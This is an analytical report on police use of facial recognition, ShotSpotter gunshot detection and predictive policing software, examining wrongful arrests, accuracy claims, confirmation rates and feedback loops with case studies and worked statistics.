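A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with Williams's name and photograph. The bank investigator told Montgomery County police that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. The investigator told the other two counties even less, writing that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in Montgomery County.

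All three forces were relying on one search by a stranger, but by then a detective in the third county could easily have believed that a person had recognised Williams and that another police force had separate grounds to suspect her. The detectives compared the photographs themselves, thought the two women looked alike, and obtained warrants. Yu and Wessler say the police concealed their reliance on facial recognition from the court.

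In June 2021 Williams went with her daughter to deliver food to a military base in Oklahoma. Guards at the gate checked her identification, found the Maryland warrants and detained her. They could not see what the warrants were based on. She spent six months in jail in Oklahoma and Maryland before the last charges were dropped.

Any of the three departments could have asked who made the match, and would have learned that nobody could vouch for it. They could also have checked where she was at the time; her family's social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. The detectives also didn't follow up on a cheque from one of the frauds, which was made out to a name unconnected with the accounts.

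### When the suspect is standing there

Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger in September 2023 after the Peppermill casino's facial recognition system matched him to another man. They believed the match over his identity documents. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have since backed him.

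The match came from a private company's system, so the officer was in a poor position to judge how often it was wrong. But even if the system was excellent, the documents should have counted heavily. Suppose the match alone made it 95% likely (odds of 19 to 1) that Killinger was the other man. Suppose also that one such man in a hundred would carry convincing papers in a false name, while nearly every innocent customer has genuine ones. The papers then cut the odds to 19 to 100, and the probability to 16%. An officer who treats the match as certain must instead conclude that the papers are fake, and will take better papers as evidence of a more skilful forger. The officer could have tested that conclusion by checking with the agency that issued them.

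In early 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, at the home he shares with his parents. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Thames Valley Police had searched the national database with footage of the burglar, and it had returned Choudhury's mugshot. He told Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, that the man in the video looked about ten years younger and had no beard. He offered the police proof on the spot that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours.

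According to Choudhury, the officers who came to interview him compared him with the footage and knew he wasn't the burglar. The arresting officers could have made the same comparison on his doorstep if they had brought the footage and been allowed to decide against arresting him. Checking the work meetings would have been even better, because it didn't depend on anyone's ability to compare faces.

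Thames Valley Police apologised for Choudhury's distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. A spokesperson said the investigating officers based it on their "own visual assessment" after the match. That assessment was a weak safeguard, because the software had already picked out a face that resembled the burglar's and the officers only confirmed the resemblance. The force also told Choudhury that bias in the software may have played a part, but an officer saw no need to raise the matter as wider "organisational learning".

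His mugshot was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Police took another mugshot this time, which makes a further false match a little more likely.

### What the Washington Post found

The Washington Post requested records from police departments across the United States to see whether these cases were part of a pattern. It identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate a match. Fifteen of the remaining 23 departments had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules.

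A department counted among the 15 if it had done this even once, so the finding doesn't mean that two thirds of arrests after a match lacked evidence. Departments with detailed records may also differ from the rest. Not everyone arrested was innocent. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and one of those people had pleaded guilty. The local prosecutor defended the practice, saying officers must be allowed "to use common sense and available methods".

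*Arrested by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of an investigation, reports that police often "confirmed" a facial recognition match using only a lineup or their own comparison of the photographs.

The newspaper also examined the eight wrongful arrests known at the time and concluded that basic police work, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos, would probably have ruled out most of the suspects before they were arrested. The table shows what the police overlooked or failed to establish, with some details from Yu and Wessler and from the ACLU complaint.

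| Person arrested | Police | What they overlooked or failed to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | DNA and fingerprints pointing to someone else; an alibi |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | Tattoos covering his arms |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | Any link to the theft beyond his appearance |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis area | Any link to the assault; the victim's lack of memory |
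| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | His alibi, at his sister-in-law's house |
| Randal Quran Reid | Georgia, on a Louisiana warrant | Whether he had ever been to Louisiana |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | Her visible pregnancy, at eight months |
| Jason Vernau | Miami | His bank records and the time of his transaction |

In Vernau's case, unlike the others, the software correctly identified the man in the surveillance picture. But the bank had sent the police a clip of the wrong customer, and Vernau was cashing a legitimate cheque of his own. Checking the timestamp could have prevented the arrest.

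Police can do better by gathering evidence beyond a facial recognition match. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used facial recognition but also gathered phone location data and social media posts. The newspaper reports more than 1,200 convictions from that investigation.

### How many cases are there?

In July 2026, the ACLU counted fifteen publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States. The fifteenth person was Jalil Richardson, from Charlotte, North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville. The list leaves out Vernau, presumably because the software identified him correctly. It also leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence arrested in 2024 over a bad cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest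 Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Including these two brings the total to at least seventeen. At least two more people were wrongfully arrested in Britain, Choudhury and a Black man to whom South Wales Police paid damages after holding him for thirteen hours.

The true number is almost certainly higher, because a wrongly arrested person often cannot find out that software was involved. When the newspaper published its investigation, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure. The complaint against Gatlin stated only that he "has been identified". Police in Austin and San Francisco got around local bans by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches, which makes the software's role even harder to trace. Courts have begun to demand more openness, as Reason's *New Jersey Supreme Court requires transparency for facial recognition evidence* (2026) reports, but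 that does little for people whose cases ended years ago.

Gatlin's wrongful arrest took more than three years to become public, and Kimberlee Williams's took almost five. If such delays are typical, many wrongful arrests from 2024 and 2025 are not yet public. The people who come forward also tend to have unusually good proof of innocence, such as bank records from another state. Gatlin thinks he was at home with his family on the day of the assault, but he couldn't be sure because the police arrested him eight months later. Someone in that position with a less determined lawyer might well have pleaded guilty.

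### Bad software or bad policing?

Defenders of facial recognition reply that errors are few compared with the number of searches, and that careless detectives are to blame. British police alone run about 300,000 searches a year on the national database. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* argues that police, not the software, usually make the mistakes. Reason's *AI facial recognition didn't put this Tennessee grandma in jail* (2026) blames bad policing for what happened to Lipps. Clearview told A&E that its product "generates leads" and does not make identifications.

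Dividing wrongful arrests by searches makes the error rate look small, because many searches return nobody and many of the rest lead to no arrest. Dividing London's false alerts by all the faces scanned has the same effect. The useful figure is the share of arrests after a match in which the police arrested the wrong person, but nobody knows what it is.

The number of known cases also doesn't establish how often matches lead to wrongful arrests. Clearview has told potential investors that 3,100 US police departments use its tools. If each made ten arrests a year after a match, a 1% error rate would mean about 310 wrongful arrests a year, and a 0.01% rate would mean about three. Known cases have averaged two or three a year since 2019. That fits the lower rate if nearly every wrongful arrest becomes public, and the higher rate if roughly one in a hundred does.

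Careless detective work is a strong explanation for wrongful arrests that follow facial recognition matches. In nearly every case, an ordinary check would have cleared the suspect, but the police didn't make it or ignored the result. Witnesses also picked the wrong people long before facial recognition existed. The National Registry of Exonerations lists 986 exonerations since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness identification, more than a quarter of the total.

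But the software also changes what counts as careless. Comparing two faces and then showing a witness a lineup might be enough if a fingerprint had led the detective to the suspect. After a search of millions of photographs, the detective and the witness are mostly judging the same resemblance that the software already found. The search also brings in people the local police would otherwise never have heard of. Without it, Fargo's police probably would not have arrested a grandmother in Tennessee, however lazy they were. Both the software and the detectives contributed to the errors, which leaves the question of whether better investigation would be enough to prevent them.

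Police forces could find out how often facial recognition matches lead to wrongful arrests by recording, for every search, the image, the candidates, who chose among them, what other evidence the police had before the arrest, and how the case ended. Independent reviewers would need to re-examine a random sample of the cases, including guilty pleas, because an innocent person's guilty plea would otherwise be counted as a success. Doing the same audit on arrests that began with anonymous tips would show whether matches are unusually risky or whether the police handle all weak leads badly.

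Places that have changed their rules offer another test. Since a 2024 settlement, Detroit has required independent evidence before officers seek a warrant based on a match. If wrongful arrests stop there while the software stays the same, the defenders are largely right about the remedy. The ACLU's list contains no Detroit arrest since the settlement, which is encouraging but not yet strong evidence. Detroit police made three of the known wrongful arrests in the five years before the settlement, and at that rate two years without one would happen by chance about 30% of the time.

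## What do gunshot detection alerts tell officers, and what do officers find?

Unlike a facial recognition match, which gives police a name they can check, a gunshot detection alert gives them a location, usually within a minute of a loud noise. Officers go there before anyone has established what made the noise. The best-known system is ShotSpotter, which about 170 cities use. Its maker, SoundThinking, says it is 97% accurate. In some months New York's police confirmed a shooting after only 8% of its alerts, but the two figures measure different things, so both can be right.

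### From a bang to a patrol car

SoundThinking installs microphones around a neighbourhood. Software compares when a bang reaches each one to work out where it came from, supposedly to within 80 feet, according to VerBruggen's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (2025). Several microphones have to pick up the sound, which helps to exclude firecrackers and backfiring cars because their noise doesn't carry as far, according to Mares, Murphy and Maier's study of St. Louis, *FY21 – SPI ShotSpotter Expansion Evaluation* (2026). The system can't reliably detect shots from inside a building or car, from a gun with a silencer, or from the smallest calibres.

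If the software then classifies the sound as possible gunfire, a reviewer at the company listens to the recording, looks at the waveform, and publishes or dismisses the alert. Most sounds never reach the police. St. Louis received 68,010 alerts between January 2021 and September 2025, and the system dismissed another 168,554 sounds.

In New York in June 2023, an alert reached the police 43 seconds after the noise on average. It took another 50 seconds to dispatch officers and three minutes for them to drive there. These times come from the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* of its ShotSpotter contract. Officers in New York and Chicago also get alerts on their phones, and in Chicago they may set off without waiting for a dispatcher.

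The alert gives the time, the location and the number of shots, and sometimes indicates possible multiple shooters or an automatic weapon. In Fayetteville, North Carolina, each alert is also labelled as multiple gunshots, a single gunshot or "probable gunfire". But microphones can't show who fired, whether anyone is hurt or which way the shooter went. The first person an officer meets could be the shooter, a victim or a neighbour who came out to look. One Chicago officer responding to an alert fired toward a boy.

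SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims*, a reply to a group that campaigns against the company's gunshot detection system, argues that officers arrive better informed with the system than without it. This is often true of the location, since a 911 caller may know only that the shots were close. But a caller may also have seen a man in a red coat run into an alley, and the dispatcher can ask the caller questions.

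### Where the 97% comes from

SoundThinking doesn't find out what caused each noise. Police departments tell the company about possible mistakes, the company decides which of them really were mistakes, and every other alert counts as correct. Its contracts generally guarantee 90% accuracy, using this formula:

accuracy = 1 − (reported false alerts + reported missed shots) / (alerts + reported missed shots)

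SoundThinking hired Edgeworth Economics to check its records, and the resulting *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* puts accuracy at 97.69%. The firm could check whether SoundThinking had counted the reported errors properly, but not how many errors went unreported.

SoundThinking also gives a false positive rate of 0.5%. The company includes this in its overall error rate, so it appears to be a share of alerts rather than of harmless noises. In effect, the company is claiming that about 99.5% of its alerts are for real gunfire. New York's police classed 5% of their alerts in June 2023 as unfounded, ten times the company's rate. ShotSpotter published 291,726 alerts in 2021, according to the Associated Press, so the difference between the two rates would be about 13,000 false alerts a year.

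In its reply to Campaign Zero, SoundThinking says it is standard practice for police to report errors and not to confirm alerts. It adds that police have good reason to report errors, because they pay less if accuracy falls below 90%. In New York, that incentive covers only missed shots. The city's contract divides the number of alerts by the number of alerts plus missed shots, which counts false alerts as correct. In February 2022, the company published 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed 30 known shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 false alerts would have raised the score to the 90% target.

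Some departments report errors much more diligently than others. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* finds that measured accuracy doesn't seem to depend on how much a department reports. This is some evidence that lax reporting doesn't inflate the accuracy figures, but even a diligent department can report a false alert only if its officers discover what made the noise. Of the 940 alerts in New York in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, classed 47 as unfounded, and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings.

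If the city had reported all 47 unfounded alerts and no missed shots, the company's formula would have given 95%. Confirmed shootings made up 13% of the alerts. The system's precision that month could have been anywhere between 13% and 95%.

Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), who assess the product by the standards of software engineering, say that the company's way of calculating the 97% figure lacks scientific rigour. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), an article in a Stanford law journal, says that the company has largely skipped the validation tests and error analysis that forensic methods need. This criticism is fair, because customer complaints, though good for finding faults in a product, are a poor measure of how often it is right.

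### What officers find at the scene

The auditors' figures are *confirmation rates*, the share of alerts for which police find evidence on the scene. The New York figures below come from the Comptroller's audit of the city's contract, and the Chicago figures come from the city's Office of Inspector General, in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). The North Carolina figures come from researchers working with Duke University's law school, in *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (Cook and Soliman, 2024) and *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025). Two of the three St. Louis authors work for the city's police. SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter, published the Detroit figure in *The Real Math Behind Detroit's Gunshot Detection Debate*.

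| City and period | What counted as confirmation | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| New York, eight months in 2022–23 | A gun, casings, video, a witness, a victim, an arrest or a 911 call reporting a shooting | 8–20% |
| Chicago, January 2020 – May 2021 | Police recorded a likely gun crime | 9.1% (10.9% of alerts with a recorded outcome) |
| Durham, December 2022 – December 2023 | Police found evidence of a shooting and filed a crime report | 16% |
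| Fayetteville, September 2023 – March 2025 | Any physical evidence, witness, victim, arrest or case report | 33% |
| St. Louis, Dutchtown area, March – September 2025 | Police opened a crime report | 9% at first, about 28% after follow-up |
| Detroit, three years | Police recovered shell casings | about 12% |

The definitions differ too much to rank the cities from the table. Chicago's count includes illegal gun possession, so an alert would count as confirmed if an officer found an unlicensed pistol on someone who had never fired it. But Chicago's Inspector General kept alerts marked as duplicates, which lowers the rate if several alerts came from one shooting that police recorded once.

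A low confirmation rate also doesn't show that most alerts were wrong. Someone may fire a revolver, which doesn't eject its casings, or pick the casings up. A single casing is easy to miss in the grass at night. Leaving aside evidence that turns up by coincidence,

confirmation rate = precision × chance that police find evidence of a real shot

A rate of 13% could mean that every alert was correct and police found evidence of about one shot in eight, or that a quarter of the alerts were correct and police found evidence of half of those shots.

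In St. Louis, when the first officers find nothing, police sometimes send someone back to look again, often in daylight. In Dutchtown, where ShotSpotter was new, they did this for nearly every alert, and the share with evidence roughly tripled. First-response figures like Chicago's may therefore greatly underestimate precision. The St. Louis study's citywide rate of 28% is too high because it adds the 6% of incidents where the first officers found evidence to the 22% of follow-up investigations that found some, although police followed up only about a quarter of the alerts. Counting both searches, police found evidence in about 13% of all incidents.

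Police are much more likely to find evidence after an alert when a resident also calls 911. In Durham, they confirmed 45% of alerts that came with a call and 9% of those that didn't. In Fayetteville, the figures were 67% and 24%. Part of the reason may be that an alert is less likely to be false when a caller also reports gunfire. But people are also more likely to call about a long burst of gunfire or a wounded neighbour, and these incidents leave more evidence. The gap therefore can't show how many of the alerts without a call were false, and Gettleman and Kendall acknowledge that their data can't settle how accurate the system is.

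Police also fail to confirm many reports of gunfire from the public. Durham's police confirmed 34% of such 911 reports, about twice the rate for alerts. In Kansas City, police were 15% more likely to class an alert as unfounded than a call, according to the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. Calls did better than alerts in both cities, but rejecting every source with a low confirmation rate would also mean ignoring many 911 calls.

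### Missed shots and live-fire tests

Shootings the system misses are easier to count, at least when there is a victim. Durham's police knew of 52 incidents in the pilot area in which a bullet wounded or killed someone. ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 of them. People called 911 about 50, including all but two of the 26 with alerts.

The comparison is a little unfair to ShotSpotter, because some of those shots came from indoors or from inside cars. But Cook and Soliman attribute eight of the 26 misses to faults. In three cases a reviewer wrongly dismissed the sound, in four the system produced no signal, and in one it gave the wrong location. Even if the other 18 shootings were all beyond what the system can detect, it detected only 26 of the remaining 34, or 76%.

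In St. Louis, Mares and colleagues matched alerts to 94 of 144 outdoor gun homicides, or 65%. Another 19 homicides matched sounds the system had dismissed. Some of these matches may be coincidences in neighbourhoods with frequent alerts, since 15 of 52 indoor homicides also matched an alert. Mares and colleagues suspect that police recorded the wrong type of location for some of the indoor cases.

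Police can also test the system by firing guns at known times and places. VerBruggen cites tests in which it detected from 70% of shots in St. Louis to more than 99% in Charleston. Such tests are a good way to measure what share of shots the system catches and how accurately it locates them. They are most convincing if the company's reviewers don't know a test is under way.

But live-fire tests can't show how often the system mistakes other sounds for gunshots. Suppose that the microphones pick up 1,000 gunshots and 10,000 other bangs in a year, and that the system sends alerts for 90% of the gunshots and 2% of the other bangs. It would send 900 correct alerts and 200 false ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, would be 82%. In a neighbourhood with the same number of gunshots but more fireworks, and so 40,000 other bangs, it would send 800 false alerts and precision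 would fall to 53%, even though a live-fire test would still show that it detects 90% of gunshots.

Setting off firecrackers and nail guns during the test would supply the missing error rate, but the testers would still need to know how common such noises are in the neighbourhood. A more direct method would be to investigate a random sample of real alerts as thoroughly as possible, using nearby cameras, a second search in daylight and door-to-door interviews. Some alerts would remain unresolved, but the range of possible answers would be much narrower than New York's 13% to 95%.

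### Faster arrivals and unreported shootings

SoundThinking (2024) complained that New York's auditors had measured "the wrong thing", and said that what matters is whether police learn of gunfire quickly and save lives. There is good evidence that alerts help police learn of gunfire quickly. In New York, officers reached the scene of an alert in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for a 911 call about shots outdoors. The police pointed out that the gain is larger than this, because people often hesitate before they call. In Durham, the system cut the median response time by about 1.2 minutes. Fayetteville's police dispatched officers more than two minutes sooner after an alert than after a call.

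Those gains depend on having officers available. In Dutchtown, it typically took over 14 minutes to dispatch an officer to an alert, slightly longer than for a call about gunfire. Alerts come mostly at night, when St. Louis has the fewest officers on duty. In Chicago, officers were sent to alerts about 70 times a day, and Topper and Ferrazares (2023) found that this delayed police responses to 911 emergencies. Cook and Soliman do not endorse that finding. In Durham, alerts added only about 2% to the city's calls of the same priority.

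ShotSpotter also leads police to shootings that nobody phoned in. In New York, 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023 had no matching call. In Durham, 73 of 282 had none, and police made arrests in seven of those cases, six of them connected with the shooting. One night in May 2023, officers responding to an alert stopped a car that was taking a wounded man for treatment. Nobody had reported the shooting, and the casings officers found helped them arrest a suspect the following week.

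The company says 80–90% of gunfire goes unreported. The best-known estimate, that people report only 12% of shootings, comes from ShotSpotter's own alerts in Washington, DC, so it is accurate only if those alerts were all gunfire. If half of them were fireworks that nobody reported, residents would have reported 24% of the real shootings. The company's claim is clearly wrong for the most serious shootings, at least in Durham, where people reported 50 of the 52 with a victim.

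Residents may also call 911 less often if they expect the microphones to alert police. In Detroit, weekly 911 calls about gunshots fell by 42% after ShotSpotter arrived but recovered over the following year, according to *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, a brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School. Cook and Soliman found no clear sign of a drop in Durham. If calls do drop, police lose a second report of the noise and any description of a suspect, which a microphone can't provide.

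### Fewer shootings, more solved cases?

Most studies have not found that gunshot detection helps police catch shooters or deters them, even though officers arrive sooner and collect more shell casings. In *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, criminologist Eric Piza reports that police in Chicago and Kansas City recovered more guns in the areas with ShotSpotter, but that the system had no effect on shootings, fatal or not, or on the share of gun crimes that police solved. In Durham, ShotSpotter made no measurable difference to arrests or evidence in cases where someone had also called 911.

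Two recent studies are more favourable. Davis et al. conclude that ShotSpotter reduced violent crime in Detroit, although police did not solve a larger share of cases and handled 322% more gunshot reports. In the second study, gun assaults in Dutchtown fell by about 40% relative to a neighbouring area. That result covers only six months and 28 assaults, and it was not statistically significant for outdoor assaults alone, which ShotSpotter should affect most. Police in Dutchtown collected many more casings but did not make more gun arrests.

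VerBruggen points out that many of the studies have wide margins of error, so they can't rule out a small benefit. Because a single murder does enormous harm, a small benefit might justify the system's cost of $65,000 to $90,000 per square mile each year. That is a reasonable argument for more testing, but it would justify almost any cheap measure whose effect is too small to detect. SoundThinking calls it the "wrong expectation" that its product should reduce gun violence, but also cites three studies in which gun assaults or aggravated assaults fell by between 26% and 46%.

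In Detroit, SoundThinking and opponents of the contract disagree about how many arrests the system has produced. SoundThinking says it led to 373 arrests in 2024 and produced over 24,000 alerts in three years. The University of Michigan's Ford School brief, which opposes renewing the contract, cites a study by Dawson Kinsman and colleagues in which only two of nearly 6,000 alerts led to an arrest. The two counts evidently cover different alerts and probably different arrests. For example, an arrest made weeks later based on a shell casing might appear in only one of them. Checking either claim properly would require a list that links each arrest to an alert.

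### Stops after an alert, and stops without one

Chicago's Inspector General found that officers recorded at least one stop after 1,056 of the 50,176 alerts, or 2.1%, and stopped 1,740 people in all. They patted someone down after 825 of those alerts and recovered a gun after 152. The true number of stops is probably higher, because many stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but did not include an alert's reference number.

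There were 1,366 such reports, and the Inspector General's staff read a random sample of 72. In ten of the 72, officers who were not responding to a particular alert cited the number of past alerts in the area as one reason for stopping or searching somebody. US courts let officers consider this factor but not rely on it alone. If the sample was typical, officers cited past alerts in this way in about 190 reports over seventeen months.

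In one of the ten stops, a pedestrian swore at passing officers and showed them a middle finger. The officers noticed something heavy in the front pocket of the person's hoodie and thought it might be a gun because of "many Shot Spotter alerts and gang activity" nearby. They found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest.

The use of past alerts is troubling because police had found no gun crime after about nine in ten of them. Many of those noises may have been gunshots, but an officer who counts alerts includes the unconfirmed ones. If the system often misclassifies fireworks as gunfire, a street with many fireworks will seem to have many shootings, and everyone who walks there will seem slightly more suspect.

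However, the National Institute of Justice reports that research in Chicago and Kansas City found no increase in police enforcement after alerts compared with 911 calls. SoundThinking says there is no evidence that its alerts put officers on edge or create dangerous situations.

This finding is compatible with the Inspector General's. Officers may treat people similarly after alerts and calls, but ShotSpotter sends them out more often. In Durham it more than doubled the number of gunfire reports in the pilot area, so total encounters could rise even if officers behaved the same way at each scene. Stops based on an area's history would also be hard to find by comparing responses to alerts and calls, because officers making those stops weren't responding to either.

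Durham's police ordered their officers not to detain or arrest anyone "based solely on a ShotSpotter notification". Nobody filed a complaint about the alert responses during the year-long pilot, but this is weak evidence of how officers behaved, because the pilot covered only three square miles and people don't always complain about a stop. The order also did not cover an officer who cites an area's past alerts along with a bulging pocket, since that officer is not relying solely on a notification. Covering that case would take a second rule, such as one that lets only confirmed alerts count towards an area's reputation.

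## What changes when the alert is a prediction?

A gunshot alert comes after a noise, and a facial recognition alert comes after a face has passed a camera, so officers have a past event to investigate. They can look for casings or ask for identification, though they may not find anything. *Predictive policing* software instead forecasts where crime is likely or who is likely to be involved in it. An officer who acts on a forecast would usually find nothing even if the forecasts were excellent.

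Suppose good software picks street corners where the chance of a robbery during a shift is 1 in 100, and useless software picks corners where it is 1 in 1,000. An officer would have a quiet shift 99% of the time with the good software and 99.9% of the time with the useless software, so one quiet shift is almost no evidence about which kind the officer has. Three hundred quiet shifts in a row would be fairly good evidence against the software, because good software would produce such a run only about 5% of the time. But the patrols may have deterred robberies that the software correctly predicted.

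### Forecasting places

The best-known place-based system was PredPol, which its maker renamed Geolitica in 2021. It divided a city into boxes about 500 feet across and used the type, place and time of past crimes to estimate which boxes were most at risk. Al-Sibai, in *Minority Report*, compares the algorithm to those that predict earthquake aftershocks. The idea is that one burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while. In a version that PredPol's developers published in 2015, the expected rate of crime in a box is

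rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ωd)

Here μ is the box's long-run background rate, and the sum adds a boost for each past crime in the box. In each boost, d is the number of days since the crime, θ is the average number of further crimes a crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the boost fades. The software ranks the boxes by the resulting rate and gives police the top ones to patrol.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports a test of these forecasts in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, Geolitica gave Plainfield's police 23,760 forecasts, or 80 a day. Each named a box, a type of crime and a shift of just over eleven hours. The journalists excluded 129 forecasts whose boxes officers had visited, because a patrol might have prevented the crime, and checked the other 23,631 against crime reports.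 According to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), they counted a forecast as correct if police recorded a crime of the right type during the shift and within the box, which they enlarged slightly to 600 feet across.

Fewer than 100 of the forecasts, or under 0.5%, were correct. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary. Across all the crime types it forecast, the software predicted 34 of the 336 crimes that people or officers reported.

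The Markup concluded that this was "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". That seems too harsh for robberies and assaults. Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for roughly 465 of the enlarged boxes. Placing the robbery and assault forecasts at random would have produced about three matches, while the software produced 32. Its advantage over chance was smaller for burglary, where random forecasts would have produced about four matches and the software anticipated eight burglaries. A hit rate below 1% mostly reflects how rare robberies are in any one box on any one shift.

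But doing better than random guesses is a low standard, because crime is heavily concentrated. In a Seattle study that The Markup cites, half of reported incidents happened on 4.5% of the blocks. Officers who know their city can pick many of those blocks without software. Elgin, Illinois, used Geolitica and then dropped it. Its police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote that many officers thought they could make similar predictions themselves.

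The forecasts also do little to help police catch anyone in the act. Plainfield's software listed about twenty boxes per shift. An officer who divided the shift equally among them would spend 34 minutes in each, and would be present for the predicted crime in about one of every 3,600 robbery or assault forecasts. None of the 38 police departments in The Markup's investigation could point to an arrest that came directly from a forecast. If place-based forecasts help, they must do so mainly by deterring crime.

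The Plainfield test couldn't measure deterrence. Officers visited 44 of the boxes with a robbery or assault forecast, and nobody reported a matching crime in any of them. But at a hit rate of 0.6%, one would expect only about 0.26 matching crimes in 44 boxes even without patrols. Plainfield's police also said they never used the software to direct patrols and that those visits were coincidences.

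Field trials are a better way to measure deterrence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, describe two. In one, which PredPol's developers helped to write up, patrols in boxes chosen by software reduced crime more than patrols in boxes chosen by analysts. In the other, forecasting did not reduce property crime compared with ordinary hot spot maps. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, notes that sending police to hot spots is backed by some of the strongest evidence in criminology. A map provides most of that benefit, so software is worth buying only if it works better than the map.

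### From patrols to records and back

Forecasts rely on crime records, which depend partly on where police go. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but last month, by chance, police recorded 11 offences in the first and 10 in the second. Each day the software sends the city's only spare patrol to the district with more recorded crime, where the officers find one offence that nobody would have reported, such as drug possession. After 100 days, the records show 111 offences in the first district and still 10 in the second. These records look like overwhelming evidence that the first district is worse, but no patrol has checked the second.

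Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove that a runaway feedback loop can occur in a mathematical model of a predictive policing system. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) summarises work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who found that PredPol's model would predict hot spots in predominantly Black neighbourhoods, where new arrests would feed back into the data.

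Defenders of the software reasonably reply that victims report most burglaries, robberies and car thefts whether or not a patrol is nearby. Most of Geolitica's forecasts in Plainfield were for these crimes. If residents of each district in the example also report one crime a day, the records after 100 days are 211 to 110. The ratio is much smaller than without those reports, but the first district still looks nearly twice as bad as the second and still gets every patrol. In Ensign and colleagues' model, too, reports from the public weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it.

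There are two other reasons to doubt that the loop is always strong. Patrols may deter crime, which lowers the crime count in the district they visit and therefore lowers its forecasts. Officers may also ignore the forecasts. In eleven departments that shared arrest data, The Markup found that arrest rates in the boxes were the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime there that day. The same investigation found that Geolitica disproportionately directed police to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents, but those forecasts can't do much to change the records if officers don't follow them.

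Ensign and colleagues show that correcting the software's inputs can stop the loop. One simple correction would be to divide the number of offences officers find by the time they spend looking. In the example, that gives one offence per day of patrol in the first district and no estimate for the second, so the police would also have to patrol the second district occasionally. To find out whether it had this problem, a department would need to record how it learned of each crime and where its officers had been. Plainfield's crime reports didn't show whether an officer or a member of the public had reported the incident.

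### Chicago's list of people

Person-based systems forecast who will be involved in crime. In March 2013, Chicago's police put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List, which officers called the "heat list". The first version counted how often someone had been arrested with a person who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a person. Police headquarters then adjusted the list by hand. Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation followed what happened over the next year.

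| Group | People | Killed within a year | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Not on the list, but linked to a homicide victim through arrests | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Others with an arrest record | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| No criminal record | Almost 2 million | 85 | Under 0.005% |

The list ranked risk quite well. About one Chicagoan in 7,000 was killed that year, compared with one in 142 people on the list, so listed people were about fifty times as likely to be killed as the average resident. (The paper's figure of 233 times compares them with people who had no criminal record.) Yet 423 of the 426 people on the list were not killed, because even fifty times the average risk was less than 1 percent.

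A longer list would have included more of the victims, but a smaller share of the people on it would have been victims. Adding everyone with a link to a homicide victim would have covered 67 of the city's 405 victims instead of three, and 99.6% of the people on the list would have survived the year. Shootings are more common than killings, but only 29 of the 426 people on the actual list were involved in a shooting, as a victim or an arrested suspect.

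Later versions were apparently much better. According to the developers, 29% of the top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that is right, the forecast is impressive, although 71% were not involved and the 29% includes victims. Whether it is good enough depends on what the police do with it. Offering job training to 400 people is cheap and does little harm to the 284 who didn't need it, but treating all 400 as probable gunmen is much harder to justify.

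Chicago's police never settled which of these they were doing. Headquarters gave commanders almost no guidance, and most commanders told officers to make contact with the people on the list. Being listed didn't measurably change anyone's chance of being shot or killed, compared with similar people who weren't listed, but listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that, after a shooting, officers looked for suspects on what was meant to be a list of potential victims, which is how the police explained the result to them. The estimate rests on only nine arrests of listed people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The arrests might also be a good outcome, if those nine people were guilty and would otherwise have escaped.

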